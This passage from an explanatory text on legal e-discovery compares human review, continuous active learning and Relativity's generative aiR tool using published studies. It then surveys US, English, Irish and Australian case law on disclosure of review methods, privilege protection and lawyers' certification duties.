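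### What a human filter gains and loses

*Humans Against the Machines* (Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues, 2021) measured this trade-off in a matter with a production of about four million documents. In a blind review, experts judged a random sample of 1,602 documents that the software had selected and lawyers had then read.

| First-pass reviewers' code | Experts: responsive | Experts: not responsive |
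|---|---:|---:|
| Responsive | 1,190 | 194 |
| Non-responsive | 57 | 161 |

Without the reviewers, all 1,602 documents would have been produced, with a precision of 78 percent. The reviewers removed 161 non-responsive documents and 57 responsive ones, which raised precision to 86 percent but lowered estimated recall from 75 to 71.6 percent.

An earlier version of the article claimed a precision of 96.4 percent. Grossman and Cormack showed that this figure could not be right in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review* (2021), and Keeling's team corrected it. Grossman and Cormack called the remaining result an "unremarkable" exchange of recall for precision, and objected that it came from a single case and had no confidence intervals. Keeling's team replied that in a production of this size, reviewers had withheld hundreds of thousands of non-responsive documents,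 some of them potentially sensitive.

The two sides disagree mostly about which party's loss matters. When reviewers hold back documents, the producing party avoids handing over 161 that it had no duty to produce, but the requesting party loses 57 that it was entitled to. Keeling and colleagues also estimated that the complete production had 92.7 percent recall, partly because low-ranked attachments were produced with their emails. But they describe the sample behind that figure as a test of documents below the software's cut-off, so the estimate seems to leave out responsive documents above the cut-off that reviewers rejected.

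### The Verizon review

Many lawyers once assumed that having a person read every document was the safest method and that software had to match it. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, tested that assumption on a review Verizon carried out when the US Department of Justice investigated its purchase of the telephone company MCI. For about four months, 225 lawyers worked 16 hours a day, seven days a week. They reviewed 1.6 million documents at a cost of $13.6 million, or about $8.50 per document.

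About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers each reread the same random sample of 5,000 documents. Two discovery companies separately classified the collection with their software. Neither the teams nor the companies knew the original codes, which were the standard for comparison.

| | Same code as the original review | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Team A | 75.6% | 48.8% | 19.7% |
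| Team B | 72.0% | 53.9% | 18.3% |
| System C | 83.2% | 45.8% | 27.1% |
| System D | 83.6% | 52.7% | 29.5% |

The software agreed with the original lawyers somewhat more often than the new teams did. Roitblat and colleagues concluded that if manual review counts as reasonable, so should software that agrees with the original lawyers as often as a new team does.

The data also suggest that the original review was a poor standard for judging the two teams. Oot, a co-author and senior Verizon litigator, decided the 1,487 documents on which the teams disagreed. His decisions and the codes on which the teams agreed gave 955 responsive documents in the sample. The original review had found 216 of them, or 23 percent. When Team A is measured against these combined codes instead of the original review, its recall rises from 49 to 77 percent and its precision from 20 to 61 percent.

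That standard favours the two teams, since it treats everything they agreed on as correct. The teams probably also read the request more broadly, because they coded 24 and 29 percent of the sample responsive, compared with 10 percent in the original review. The standard also cannot establish how good the software was, because one of the systems had learned partly from Oot's decisions. The experiment shows that a second manual review matched the original no better than the software did, but it does not show which of them was right.

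### The 2011 comparison

Grossman and Cormack's 2011 experiment had a better standard. It used five mock requests from the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference and a collection of 836,165 Enron emails and attachments. Cormack's team at the University of Waterloo had answered four of the requests, and H5, a search firm, had answered the fifth. The experiment compared their results with those of the conference's first-pass reviewers, who were mainly law students for two requests and lawyers from document review companies for three. These reviewers had coded samples, from which Grossman and Cormack estimated the result of reading every document. The standard for judging both was the reviewers' coding after a senior lawyer had decided the appeals.

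| Subject of the request | Recall, software-assisted | Recall, manual | Precision, software-assisted | Precision, manual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 77.8 | 75.6 | 91.2 | 5.0 |
| Deals under an accounting standard | 67.3 | 79.9 | 88.4 | 26.7 |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5 | 25.2 | 69.2 | 12.5 |
| Destruction of documents | 76.2 | 36.9 | 84.4 | 25.5 |
| Football | 76.1 | 79.0 | 90.7 | 89.0 |
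| Average | 76.7 | 59.3 | 84.7 | 31.7 |

*Figures are percentages.*

The difference in average precision between the software-assisted and manual reviews was far too large to be chance, but the difference in average recall was not statistically significant. In the software-assisted reviews, people read an average of 1.9 percent of the collection. Some of the manual reviewers' mistakes were obvious. One reviewer rejected an email whose writer planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m., although the request was about destroying documents.

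Even a modest error rate can produce precision as low as the 5 percent on commodity deals. Roughly 2,500 documents in the collection were responsive to that request. Reviewers who wrongly accept 4 percent of the rest add over 30,000 non-responsive documents. The Waterloo team read only about 6,000 documents for the request, so the same error rate would have added fewer than 200. Reviewers can therefore be far more precise when software has already removed most of the irrelevant material.

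The 2011 experiment compared filtered review with exhaustive manual review, so it supports ordinary CAL more than producing documents that nobody has read. Later writers often treated its result as proof that software beats people. Keeling and colleagues objected that people had helped the software-assisted teams. A person had looked at every document Waterloo submitted, though often for only about three seconds. In their 2021 reply, Grossman and Cormack agreed that their experiment had not tested software working alone.

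The choice of teams and the appeals process also favoured the software-assisted side. Grossman and Cormack used the results of two strong teams, one of them Cormack's own. These teams chose which codes to appeal and had a strong incentive to choose those that hurt their scores, while the first-pass reviewers could not appeal.

### Scalable continuous active learning

In ordinary CAL, people read every document they produce, so if a million documents are responsive to a request, they must read at least a million. Cormack and Grossman designed a scalable version, S-CAL, that lets lawyers decide in advance how much to read.

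Chhatwal and colleagues describe a method in which the software draws a large sample of the collection and runs the CAL loop on it until the sample is exhausted. Reviewers need to code only some of the documents, and the software weights each coded document to account for the others it represents. If reviewers code 20 documents from a group of 200 and find 5 responsive, the software estimates that about 50 in the group are responsive. The finished model then scores the whole collection.

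The weighted codes also let the software estimate recall and precision at every cut-off. *QuOTeS* (2023) notes that this helps lawyers set the threshold. Suppose S-CAL estimates that a collection holds 25,000 responsive documents. Producing the top 28,000 documents might give 80 percent recall and 71 percent precision, while producing the top 45,000 might give 90 percent recall and 50 percent precision. The lawyers can choose between these cut-offs before anyone reads beyond the training documents.

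Ordinary CAL removes the need to decide whether a model is good enough to classify documents nobody will read, but S-CAL brings it back. S-CAL's estimates also depend on how reviewers interpret the request.

### Written instructions instead of examples

A generative review tool classifies documents using a prompt, which is a written description of what is responsive. Relativity's *aiR for Review* explains that the company's tool sends documents to a language model one at a time, and that the model does not learn from documents it has already classified. A tired reviewer therefore cannot shift the results halfway through, but an error in the prompt can affect every document.

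*Beyond the Bar*, a study by Relativity and Redgrave Data, compares the prompt to the review protocol that lawyers already write for first-pass reviewers. The comparison is apt, except that a contract lawyer can ask what an unclear protocol means.

A language model can also make decisions on documents in a CAL review. JD Supra's *Transform Predictive Discovery Workflows With AI Review* describes using these decisions to train the ranking, and advises the case team to monitor and validate them. Without such checks, the model would train the ranking and also decide on the documents the ranking selects.

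Grossman, Cormack and Baron argued in *Does the LLMperor Have New Clothes?* (2024) that nobody would know whether language models worked for discovery until researchers had tested well-defined, reproducible methods on benchmarks and lawyers had validated them in each application. They add, in an extract from National Law Review, that the right answer depends on names, dates and legal issues particular to the case. A model's general training may not cover these, so the lawyer has to supply them.

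### The opioid-archive study

In June 2026 Redgrave published such a test, comparing aiR with a managed review that used Relativity's active-learning product. The 45,004 documents came from the files of Mallinckrodt, which supplied nearly 40 percent of the opioid pills sold in US pharmacies between 2006 and 2012, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Mallinckrodt Litigation Documents*. A document was responsive only if it contained evidence that the company had complied with federal requirements, violated them or recklessly disregarded them. Mentioning opioids or sales was not enough.

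For the managed review, a team of 24 coded 34,409 documents in the order the software served them. The team later coded the other 10,595 so that every document had a human code. For the aiR review, a lawyer wrote and refined the prompt. An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the results of either review.

| | aiR | Managed review with active learning |
|---|---:|---:|
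| Responsive documents found, of the 73 in the sample | 64 | 47 |
| Recall | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Lawyers' time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

In *Results Are In*, Keeling, the study's lead author, argues that aiR's lower precision is often acceptable when a missed document could change the case. Keeling also accepts that the wider selection would send more documents to people for possible review, which the 18 hours do not include. Judging by the sample, aiR selected about 10,000 documents, about 7,000 of them not responsive by the expert's standard. Reading all 10,000 at the managed team's pace would take roughly 250 to 330 hours. The saving would still be large, but it would fall from 98 percent of the managed team's hours to around 70 to 75 percent.

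Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a less publicised result. The managed team checked its work with the usual elusion test, which samples only the documents set aside without review, and estimated that it had found 100 percent of the responsive material. A random sample of the whole collection put recall at 64 percent. Reviewers had seen and rejected most of the missing documents, so the elusion test did not cover them.

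The researchers also asked the expert to reconsider 151 documents that the expert had coded non-responsive and aiR had selected. This time the expert could see aiR's reasons and citations, and changed 10 of the codes to responsive. Keeling presents this as an example of aiR helping a human expert. Cameron replies that nobody tested whether the reasons were right or merely persuasive, since no second expert checked the changes and nobody asked the first to reconsider any "responsive" codes. The expert also did not reread a comparison group of documents without aiR's reasons. The Virginia archivist changed many codes on a second reading without seeing software-generated reasons for either answer, so some of the 10 changes might have happened anyway.

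### The October reanalysis

Cormack and Grossman obtained the data from Redgrave and published their reanalysis in October 2026. Their main objection is that the headline compared aiR's unfiltered result with a filtered one.

| | Recall if reviewers make the final decision | Recall if the software's selection is final |
|---|---:|---:|
| aiR | 59.5% | 87.7% |
| Relativity's active learning | 64.4% | 97.2% |

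Comparing figures within a column removes aiR's advantage, but neither column is a very good test. The first-pass reviewers rejected 34 percent of the documents that the expert accepted. Those rejections limited recall to about 66 percent for any software, so the first column mainly measures the reviewers. The 97.2 percent in the second column comes from counting all 34,409 documents served to the team, three-quarters of the collection. Producing them all would have given a precision of about 9 percent. Cormack and Grossman concede that courts and parties would probably consider such a review disproportionate.

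S-CAL provides a fairer comparison because, like aiR, it selects documents without people reading most of them. Cormack and Grossman trained it on 2,000 of the first-pass reviewers' codes, kept the expert's sample out of the training, and repeated the test 20 times. They report that S-CAL, an older and cheaper method, substantially matched aiR at both settings they examined and could reach higher recall than aiR ever did. However, Cormack and Grossman chose the comparison after seeing Redgrave's results.

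One of their own figures is more favourable to aiR. On the stricter setting, which kept only documents labelled responsive or highly responsive, aiR's decisions had an overlap of 0.42 with the expert's, compared with 0.36 for S-CAL and 0.32 for the first-pass reviewers. aiR reached nearly 88 percent recall only by including documents it had labelled marginal or failed to classify, which lowered its overlap to 0.28. The sample had only 73 responsive documents, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

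The result may also be due more to the people than to the technology. Cormack and Grossman point out that the prompt's author may have shared the expert's understanding of the request more closely than the contract reviewers did. Even so, writing a prompt has a practical advantage, because the software applies one lawyer's interpretation to every document without relying on 24 other people to follow it. A firm could get a similar benefit from S-CAL by having that lawyer code the 2,000 training documents, which would take about 50 hours at 40 documents an hour.

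Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Relativity sells aiR and published Keeling's account on its blog. Its download page for the study, *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, advertises a 98 percent reduction in review hours. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) describes the company that ran the managed review as a neutral participant whose reviewers did not know they were in a study. That company also sells AI-enabled review services. Cormack and Grossman have a stake in CAL. Redgrave deserves credit for sharing the data with likely critics, but it has kept the prompt and the process of developing it confidential, so nobody else can repeat the aiR half of the experiment.

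### What a lawyer can inspect and change

| | CAL or S-CAL | Prompt-based tool such as aiR |
|---|---|---|
| How lawyers express what they want | By coding examples | By writing criteria |
| What the software returns | A score for every document | One of a few categories, with reasons and citations |
| How lawyers correct it | Code or recode documents, then refit | Rewrite the criteria, then run the documents again |
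| Where lawyers can set the cut-off | At any score | Between categories |

A prompt is easier to read than a set of weights for thousands of words. A senior lawyer can check in a few minutes whether the prompt excludes something the request covers, which is hard to see from 2,000 coded examples. A prompt is also easier to revise. When the judge in the turbine example widened the request, the CAL team had to find and recode its old decisions on insurance letters. With a prompt, the lawyer could change one sentence and run the documents again, though the new results would need a new test.

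The reasons the tool gives for each document help less than they seem to. Cameron cites Grossman's warning that a citation shows the tool looked at the right document, but not that it interpreted the document correctly. A wrong decision may come with a fluent explanation, and a hurried reviewer may accept it.

A continuous score gives lawyers finer control over how much to produce. If a judge considers 10,000 documents too many, a CAL team can produce the 8,000 highest-scoring ones. Cormack and Grossman found only two workable cut-offs in aiR's categories and no principled way to choose between them. Continuous scores also let a team see how quickly responsive documents become scarce, which it needs to argue proportionality.

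Documents that arrive late cause more trouble for a prompt-based review than for CAL. A Relativity article explains that lawyers refine the prompt and validate it on samples meant to represent the whole collection. If new files differ from the earlier ones, the team may have to treat them as a separate project with its own samples. The existing prompt can still classify the new files, but the validation results may not apply to them.

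### Privilege

Lawyers are most reluctant to leave privilege decisions to software. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) reports that technology-assisted review has been less effective at identifying privileged documents than responsive ones, and that many practitioners still have people review the documents one by one.

Much of what makes a document privileged lies outside its text. An email from a company's lawyer is usually privileged if it gives legal advice, but may not be if it gives business advice. Forwarding privileged advice to an outsider can destroy the protection. A word-based model can learn lawyers' names and phrases such as "legal advice", but these also appear in the automatic footers of many ordinary emails. A language model can take more account of context, and the Arnold & Porter article describes the use of a generative tool, aiR for Privilege,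 on a large antitrust matter. But even that kind of tool may miss that a recipient worked for another company unless somebody supplies that information.

Mistakes about privilege also have different consequences from mistakes about responsiveness. Suppose 2,000 of the 40,000 documents ready for production are privileged, and the software finds 95 percent of those 2,000. Recall of 95 percent would be excellent for responsiveness, but here the opponent would receive the 100 privileged documents the software missed.

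Federal Rule of Evidence 502 limits the legal damage from disclosing privileged documents. Under Rule 502(b), accidental disclosure in a federal case does not forfeit the privilege if the party took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. An opponent can argue that producing documents nobody had read was not reasonable. Rule 502(d) lets a judge avoid that argument by ordering that disclosure connected with the case does not forfeit the privilege. The order can apply regardless of how much care the party took, and it binds other federal and state courts. A private agreement between the parties binds only them unless a court makes it part of an order.

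An order under Rule 502(d) can keep a privileged memo out of evidence, but opposing lawyers who have read it will still know what it says. The rule also does not protect trade secrets, medical details or embarrassing messages that are not privileged, which an unfiltered production may include. Those need a separate confidentiality order or a person to look for them.

Lawyers can delegate decisions about responsiveness and privilege to different degrees. They might let software decide which documents are responsive, then read every selected document that names a lawyer or law firm, or that a privilege model scores above a deliberately low threshold. If 6,000 of the 40,000 selected documents meet either condition, people read 15 percent of the production. To estimate how many privileged documents remain among the other 34,000, a lawyer can read a random sample of them before the production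 goes out.

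## What opponents and courts may see

A producing party's lawyers can learn a lot about their own review by sampling it. Their opponent sees the results only if the lawyers volunteer them, the two sides have agreed to exchange them, or a judge orders their disclosure. American judges have readily approved TAR since 2012, but they have been much less willing to make a party show how well it worked.

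### Four kinds of request

Lawyers often argue about "transparency" without specifying what they want to see. A requesting party may ask for any of four things:

| What the opponent asks for | What it includes in a CAL review | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Use of TAR | Notice that the party will use ranking software, and perhaps its name | How the lawyers used it |
| Settings | Keyword culling, seed, coding guidance, stopping rule | Whether reviewers followed the guidance |
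| Training decisions | Every document the reviewers coded, with its code | What remains among the unread documents |
| Validation results | Sample sizes, counts and the recall estimate | Whether someone judged the sample fairly |

An opponent has to see the sampled documents to check how fairly they were judged, so an opponent who requests validation results may also request copies of those documents.

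The Federal Rules do not expressly require a party to disclose any of the four. Any duty to do so usually comes from an order in the case, often one the parties drafted.

### Why CAL changes the dispute over training documents

With older forms of TAR, opponents worried that a mistake in the small training set would affect the whole collection, and some judges let them inspect the set or even help code it.

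CAL has no separate training set, because every document a reviewer codes trains the model. Bloomberg Law's *Using Continuous Active Learning to Solve the 'Transparency' Issue* (2015) concludes that if an opponent asks for the seed documents, a party using CAL can answer that the opponent already has them. The party hands over every responsive document that is not privileged, and those documents trained the model. Andrew Peck, then a federal magistrate judge in New York, wrote in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.* (2015) that the contents of the seed set matter much less with CAL. The seed experiments by Pickens and colleagues support his point.

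However, the Bloomberg Law argument covers only part of the training, because documents that reviewers coded non-responsive also train the model and the opponent does not receive them. In the earlier example of 500,000 documents, the opponent would get none of the 20,000 that reviewers rejected, although about 2,000 of them were responsive by the blind judge's standard. Those wrong rejections also affected the ranking. The article calls the treatment of unproduced documents "a different debate", but the two debates are hard to separate with CAL.

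An opponent who requests the complete training set in a continuous active learning review is asking for every document the reviewers rejected. Most of those documents fall outside the opponent's discovery requests, and some may be sensitive. Judges have been more willing to grant the narrower request for a random sample of them.

### Da Silva Moore, Rio Tinto and Hyles

Peck's 2012 decision in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* appears to have been the first to approve TAR. The defendant had volunteered to give the plaintiffs all its non-privileged training documents, including the irrelevant ones. Peck therefore did not have to decide whether a party could refuse such disclosure, but he strongly recommended that lawyers in later cases at least discuss it.

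By the time of *Rio Tinto*, Peck treated it as settled that a producing party may use TAR if it wants to. Courts had not settled whether that party must share its training documents. In one case, experts from both sides had coded the seed set together, and in another the judge had given the plaintiff full access to the non-privileged seed documents. In the Biomet hip implant litigation, the judge found no authority for ordering the defendant to share its seed set, but suggested that it reconsider its refusal. *Rio Tinto* did not resolve the question because the two companies had agreed to disclose the non-privileged documents in their control sets.

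Sharing training documents can expose mistakes. In *Bridgestone v. IBM*, which Peck also discusses, the judge had expected "full openness" about the software's training. The parties later reported that some seed documents listed as non-responsive were responsive.

Peck thought a requesting party could check a review in other ways, by asking for an estimate of recall at the end, looking for gaps in the production, or having someone sample the documents coded non-responsive. He also warned in the opinion against holding TAR to a higher standard than keyword searching or manual review, because parties might avoid it for fear that legal arguments would cost more than the software saved.

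*Hyles v. City of New York*, decided the next year (2016), is an example. An employee suing the city for discrimination wanted it to use TAR, but the city preferred keywords, partly because it did not think the two sides could work together on a seed set. Peck believed that TAR was generally better, particularly CAL, which removes most of the dispute about seeds, but he refused to order the city to use it.

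Peck relied on a guideline from the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, that the party responding to a request is best placed to choose how to search its own files. The search had to be reasonable and proportionate, but the city did not have to use the best available tool. If the plaintiff later showed that the production was deficient, the city might have to search again. For judges who follow *Hyles*, the responding party chooses the method, but the decision left open what that party must reveal about the results.

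### Winfield and Livingston

In *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), a housing discrimination case, the plaintiffs obtained some of the documents that the city's reviewers had rejected. The court had told the city to use TAR because its manual review was too slow. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper's *Retaining Control Over Use of Technology-Assisted Review*, the plaintiffs then complained that reviewers had rejected too many documents and so trained the software to miss responsive ones. As evidence, they cited five documents that the city had coded non-responsive but sent to them by mistake.

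Judge Katharine Parker examined a description of the city's process and a set of documents in camera, without showing them to the plaintiffs. Cuthbertson Law's *Southern District Upholds City's Use of Technology Assisted Review* explains that the judge found nothing inherently defective in the use of TAR and attributed the mistakes to human error. But the five documents justified a closer look. The city had to hand over specific disputed documents and a random sample of 300 others that it considered non-responsive, according to the discovery company CloudNine's *Court Disagrees with Plaintiff's Contentions that Defendant's TAR Process is Defective*.

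A sample of 300 rejected documents is a useful but limited check. If 1 percent of the rejected documents were responsive, the sample would contain about three responsive documents on average, with a 5 percent chance of containing none. It would be much less likely to include a document from a small group of important ones.

In *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), Parker refused the plaintiffs' request for information about the TAR process. Published summaries give different reasons. K&L Gates's note on the case describes the methods behind TAR, especially the seed set, as privileged. CloudNine attributes the refusal to a lack of evidence that the city had been grossly negligent or unreasonable. A later opponent with better evidence could overcome the second objection, but not necessarily the first.

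*Livingston v. City of Chicago* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, dealt with continuous active learning. The city wanted to use Relativity's active-learning tool on about 192,000 emails that matched the plaintiffs' search terms. The plaintiffs wanted either refined keyword searches or technology-assisted review of the whole collection, under a protocol both sides would develop.

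Judge Young Kim rejected both proposals. The city had named its software and explained how it would validate the results, which the judge considered enough in this case. The federal rules did not require the city to design the review with its opponent. The plaintiffs also feared that reviewers would train the tool badly or stop too soon. Kim replied that reviewers can disagree in a manual review too, and that the tool's quality controls, which included an elusion test, "negate Plaintiffs' concerns".

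That was too confident, because an elusion test does not cover the documents that reviewers rejected. The reasoning about keyword culling also has a gap, because a low match rate does not show how many responsive documents the search terms missed. Less than 15 percent of the nine million pages collected had matched the terms, and the judge took this as a sign that TAR would have found little in the rest. The judge's better reason for refusing to start again was that the parties had already spent nearly a year litigating how to collect and search the emails.

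### Schulte v. LinkedIn

*Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided on June 30, 2026, applied this approach to a generative tool. Premium subscribers are suing LinkedIn, alleging that it monopolised its market. LinkedIn planned to run 25 keyword searches on the files of 19 people, then have aiR classify the resulting 204,444 documents. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* reports that LinkedIn told the plaintiffs it had used no training set, that aiR would make the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people would check samples from each category.

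The plaintiffs asked Judge Laurel Beeler to prohibit the keyword culling and require LinkedIn to run aiR on all the files. She refused, partly because two people's files alone came to about 800 gigabytes. The plaintiffs had also objected to culling in general without showing that any of the 25 searches was too narrow. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) reports that Beeler ordered the two sides to discuss the searches and let the plaintiffs return to court if the two sides could not agree.

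The plaintiffs also wanted LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking aiR's work. Beeler treated this as "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how a party searched for evidence rather than the facts of the lawsuit. Courts generally disfavour such inquiries because they rarely bear on who should win and can cost more than they are worth. The judge applied the standard from *Taylor v. Google* (2024). According to DLA Piper (2026), that standard requires the requesting party to show a specific deficiency, and these plaintiffs identified only the size of the document population.

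An existing order in the case required a party to disclose that it intended to use TAR to filter out documents. Beeler held that aiR was a form of TAR and that LinkedIn had done more than the order required. ComplexDiscovery reports that Peck, now in private practice, and a colleague described *Schulte* as the first federal ruling to accept generative AI making the final responsiveness decisions. But the plaintiffs never challenged that part of the plan, so Beeler did not have to decide whether it was reasonable. Beeler's ruling also does not bind other courts.

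The plaintiffs might have learned little from the figures they asked for even if they had won, because an elusion test in the opioid comparison had failed to detect the managed review's losses. A blind sample that included rejected and culled documents would have been more informative.

### The arguments for and against disclosure

The case for disclosure has three premises. The producing party benefits if damaging documents stay out of the production. Its opponent cannot see what the search left out. The producing party also runs the tests meant to reveal omissions, so it can run them in a way that favours itself. If all three are true, the opponent needs some way to check.

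A producing party has a conflict of interest, and it could bias a review at almost any stage if it wanted to. The same conflict exists in manual review, where the law relies largely on lawyers' professional duties and their signature on the response. A motive to hide documents justifies some outside check, but it is not evidence that anyone has hidden them, and it does not justify letting the opponent supervise the review.

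The point that omissions are invisible is harder to answer. Under the specific-deficiency standard, the requesting party must show what is wrong with a production before seeing the information most likely to reveal the problem. Sometimes indirect clues, such as gaps in the dates, are enough. But the *Winfield* plaintiffs had their five documents only because the city made a mistake. The standard prevents speculative and expensive inquiries, but if a careful party leaves out a whole subject, its opponent may never get the evidence needed to meet the standard.

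Tests can also favour the producing party without anyone cheating. In one category of the Irish insurance review, an excellent recall estimate fell sharply when different reviewers judged the test sample. An opponent given only the first estimate would have been worse informed than one given nothing. This supports disclosing the missed documents and how the party drew and judged the sample, rather than a single percentage.

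Producing parties reply that they know their own files best, that coding decisions reveal their lawyers' strategy, and that nobody makes such demands of keyword searches or manual review.

The producing party usually knows where its files are, what its staff call things and which systems are hard to search. That is a good reason to let it choose the method, as the court did in *Hyles*, but a weaker reason to keep the results private, because a lawyer who knows a company's files may still not know what the search missed. The lawyers in the Blair and Maron experiment knew their case well but did not notice how much their searches had missed.

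The concern about strategy rests on the work-product doctrine, which protects material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit, especially their opinions about the case. Bloomberg Law's article describes lawyers who avoided TAR because they feared that sharing training documents would reveal their thoughts about problem documents. The strength of this concern depends on what the opponent requests. A responsive code reveals little once the party has produced the document, and a table of sample sizes and counts reveals almost nothing about strategy. Labels such as "important" or "bad for us" reveal a great deal, and detailed coding guidance might too. A judge who needs to see more sensitive material can read it privately, as Parker did.

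Prompts are harder to classify because a prompt is a lawyer's written account of what matters and also determines what the opponent receives. *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026), from the discovery case-law service Minerva26, notes two recent decisions that protected litigants' own AI prompts as work product. Those cases did not concern prompts that selected documents for production, so they do not settle whether such prompts are protected.

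The complaint about unequal treatment is fair, and it was the reason for Peck's warning in *Rio Tinto*. But courts could treat all methods equally by testing all of them. The Broiler Chicken order applied to manual review as well as TAR. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc.* (2018), which concerned keyword searching rather than TAR, the plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the null set. The defendants offered only to discuss further search terms if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that categories of documents were missing. The court sided with the plaintiffs.

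On balance, opponents and courts have a much stronger case for seeing validation results than for seeing every training decision, particularly with CAL. Results cost less to share, reveal less about strategy, and reflect mistakes by both the software and the reviewers if the sample includes the rejected documents.

### What parties can agree in advance

A requesting party can avoid the specific-deficiency standard by negotiating for information before the review begins. The parties write the terms into a protocol for electronic documents, and the judge usually enters it as an order. If one side later withholds information the protocol requires, the other can ask the judge to enforce the protocol without proving that documents are missing. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) advises parties who want access to AI metrics to include specific disclosure terms before discovery starts.

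A week after *Schulte*, another magistrate judge in the same district entered such a protocol in *James v. Cerebras Systems*. As described in eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), a party using AI to review documents must disclose:

- the model, its version and where it runs
- any culling before the AI review, such as search terms or date limits
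- the types of file the AI will not analyse, and how people will review them
- how the party trained or instructed the system, including all prompts, with any later change marked up within three business days
- the validation method and the number of documents sampled

Minerva26 adds that if a party combines keyword culling with AI, the two sides must discuss it and compare document counts with and without the culling. The requesting party may also sample what the process excluded. The *Schulte* plaintiffs had asked for much of this and been refused, so the difference was mainly in what the parties to each case had agreed to.

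A tool can meet the numerical target in the *Cerebras* protocol and still miss many responsive documents. The parties expect elusion, the share of excluded documents that are responsive, to be no higher than 3 percent. Suppose a tool selects 40,000 of 500,000 documents, 28,000 of them correctly. At 3 percent elusion, another 13,800 responsive documents remain among the 460,000 excluded, and recall is only 67 percent. If 1 percent of a collection were responsive, a tool that selected nothing would meet the target. A requesting party should also ask for recall and for copies of the responsive documents found in the sample.

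The sample size is also worth negotiating. Sidley describes *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), in which the parties disagreed about whether to measure recall or elusion and how precise the test should be. The plaintiffs proposed 98 percent confidence with a margin of error of two points, and the defendants proposed 95 percent with a margin of five. By the standard formula, the plaintiffs' proposal requires a sample of about 3,400 documents and the defendants' about 385.

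A protocol for a CAL review should also cover the stopping rule and what happens if the review fails its test. A term like the one in *Cerebras* about unreadable files would also be useful. The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023), drafted with help from judges and practitioners, provides tests for the review and for any earlier keyword culling. It is meant to give the opponent a view of the process "where trust requires it (and only where trust requires it)", and it also applies to manual review.

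A producing party may accept such terms because it wants the same information in return, or because agreeing on a test in advance makes a later demand to repeat the review less likely to succeed. Both companies in *Rio Tinto* were using TAR, so each had something to gain. An individual suing a large company has few files and less to offer in return, so the judge's willingness to press the company matters more.

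Agreements also limit the producing party. In *Progressive v. Delaney*, a 2014 case that Peck discusses, an insurer had agreed to keyword searches followed by manual review, then wanted to use TAR on the documents that matched. The judge held the insurer to its agreement despite considering TAR far more accurate. The parties should therefore specify in their protocol how either side can change methods.

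### Ireland, England and Australia

Courts elsewhere have approved TAR on similar grounds. In *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation v. Quinn* (2015), the Irish High Court allowed it over the other side's objection, provided the process was transparent enough. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision. The Supreme Court of Victoria approved it for a large construction dispute in *McConnell Dowell v. Santam* (2016), one of the first Australian decisions on the subject.

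In England, the parties in *Pyrrho v. MWB* (2016) had agreed to use TAR on about 3.1 million documents, and the High Court approved, partly because software would apply a senior lawyer's judgement consistently across the collection. That reason fits older forms of TAR better than CAL, in which the whole review team trains the model. A few months later, the court in *Brown v. BCA Trading* allowed TAR over an opponent's objection. The party with most of the documents estimated that TAR would cost £132,000 and a keyword approach at least £250,000.

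In England's Business and Property Courts, Practice Direction 57AD requires parties planning a search to discuss the use of TAR and try to agree on it, a discussion American litigants can often avoid. If the parties decide against TAR, they should explain why, particularly when there are more than 50,000 documents to review. The opponent learns about the method early but has no automatic right to a blind test of the result. Whatever search they use, parties must also disclose documents they already know harm their case.

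English judges have been more cautious about generative tools. In *Gormsen v. Meta* (December 2025), the Competition Appeal Tribunal neither required nor prohibited AI-assisted review. ComplexDiscovery, citing the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that the tribunal found such review generally acceptable as a rigorously checked supplement to human review, but doubted whether language models could handle a case that complex. LinkedIn's plan, in which people read only samples, went further than the use the tribunal described.

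## Who answers for the result

A judge may accept keyword searches, CAL or a language model, but in a US federal case a lawyer must still sign the response to each request for production. That lawyer is then responsible for a search that reviewers, a vendor and software mostly carried out.

### What the signature certifies

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(g) requires at least one lawyer for the party to sign each discovery response in the lawyer's own name. As Schieneman and Gricks (2013) explain in *The Implications of Rule 26(g) on the Use of Technology-Assisted Review*, the signer certifies that, to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief formed after a reasonable inquiry", the response follows the rules, has no improper purpose such as delay, and is neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome for the case.

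The signer does not certify that the production is complete. The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* argued otherwise, and said that by accepting TAR the court had shielded the defendant's lawyers from responsibility for a false certificate. Peck replied that they had misread the rule. The words "complete and correct" apply to initial disclosures, in which a party identifies the witnesses and documents it may use for its own case. A response to an opponent's request has to be reasonable and proportionate. Peck added that no lawyer could honestly certify completeness in a case with more than three million emails, whatever the search method. A few courts have read the rule more strictly, but Schieneman and Gricks describe Peck's reading as more widely accepted.

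If a lawyer violates the rule by signing without substantial justification, the judge must sanction the lawyer, the client or both. In *Qualcomm v. Broadcom* (2008), a judge ordered Qualcomm to pay $8.5 million over an inadequate search of its electronic files and referred six of its outside lawyers to the California Bar. The court lifted the sanctions against the lawyers in 2010. It found that they had not acted in bad faith, although none of them had taken responsibility for checking that the company had searched properly.

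### Reasonable inquiry when most documents went unread

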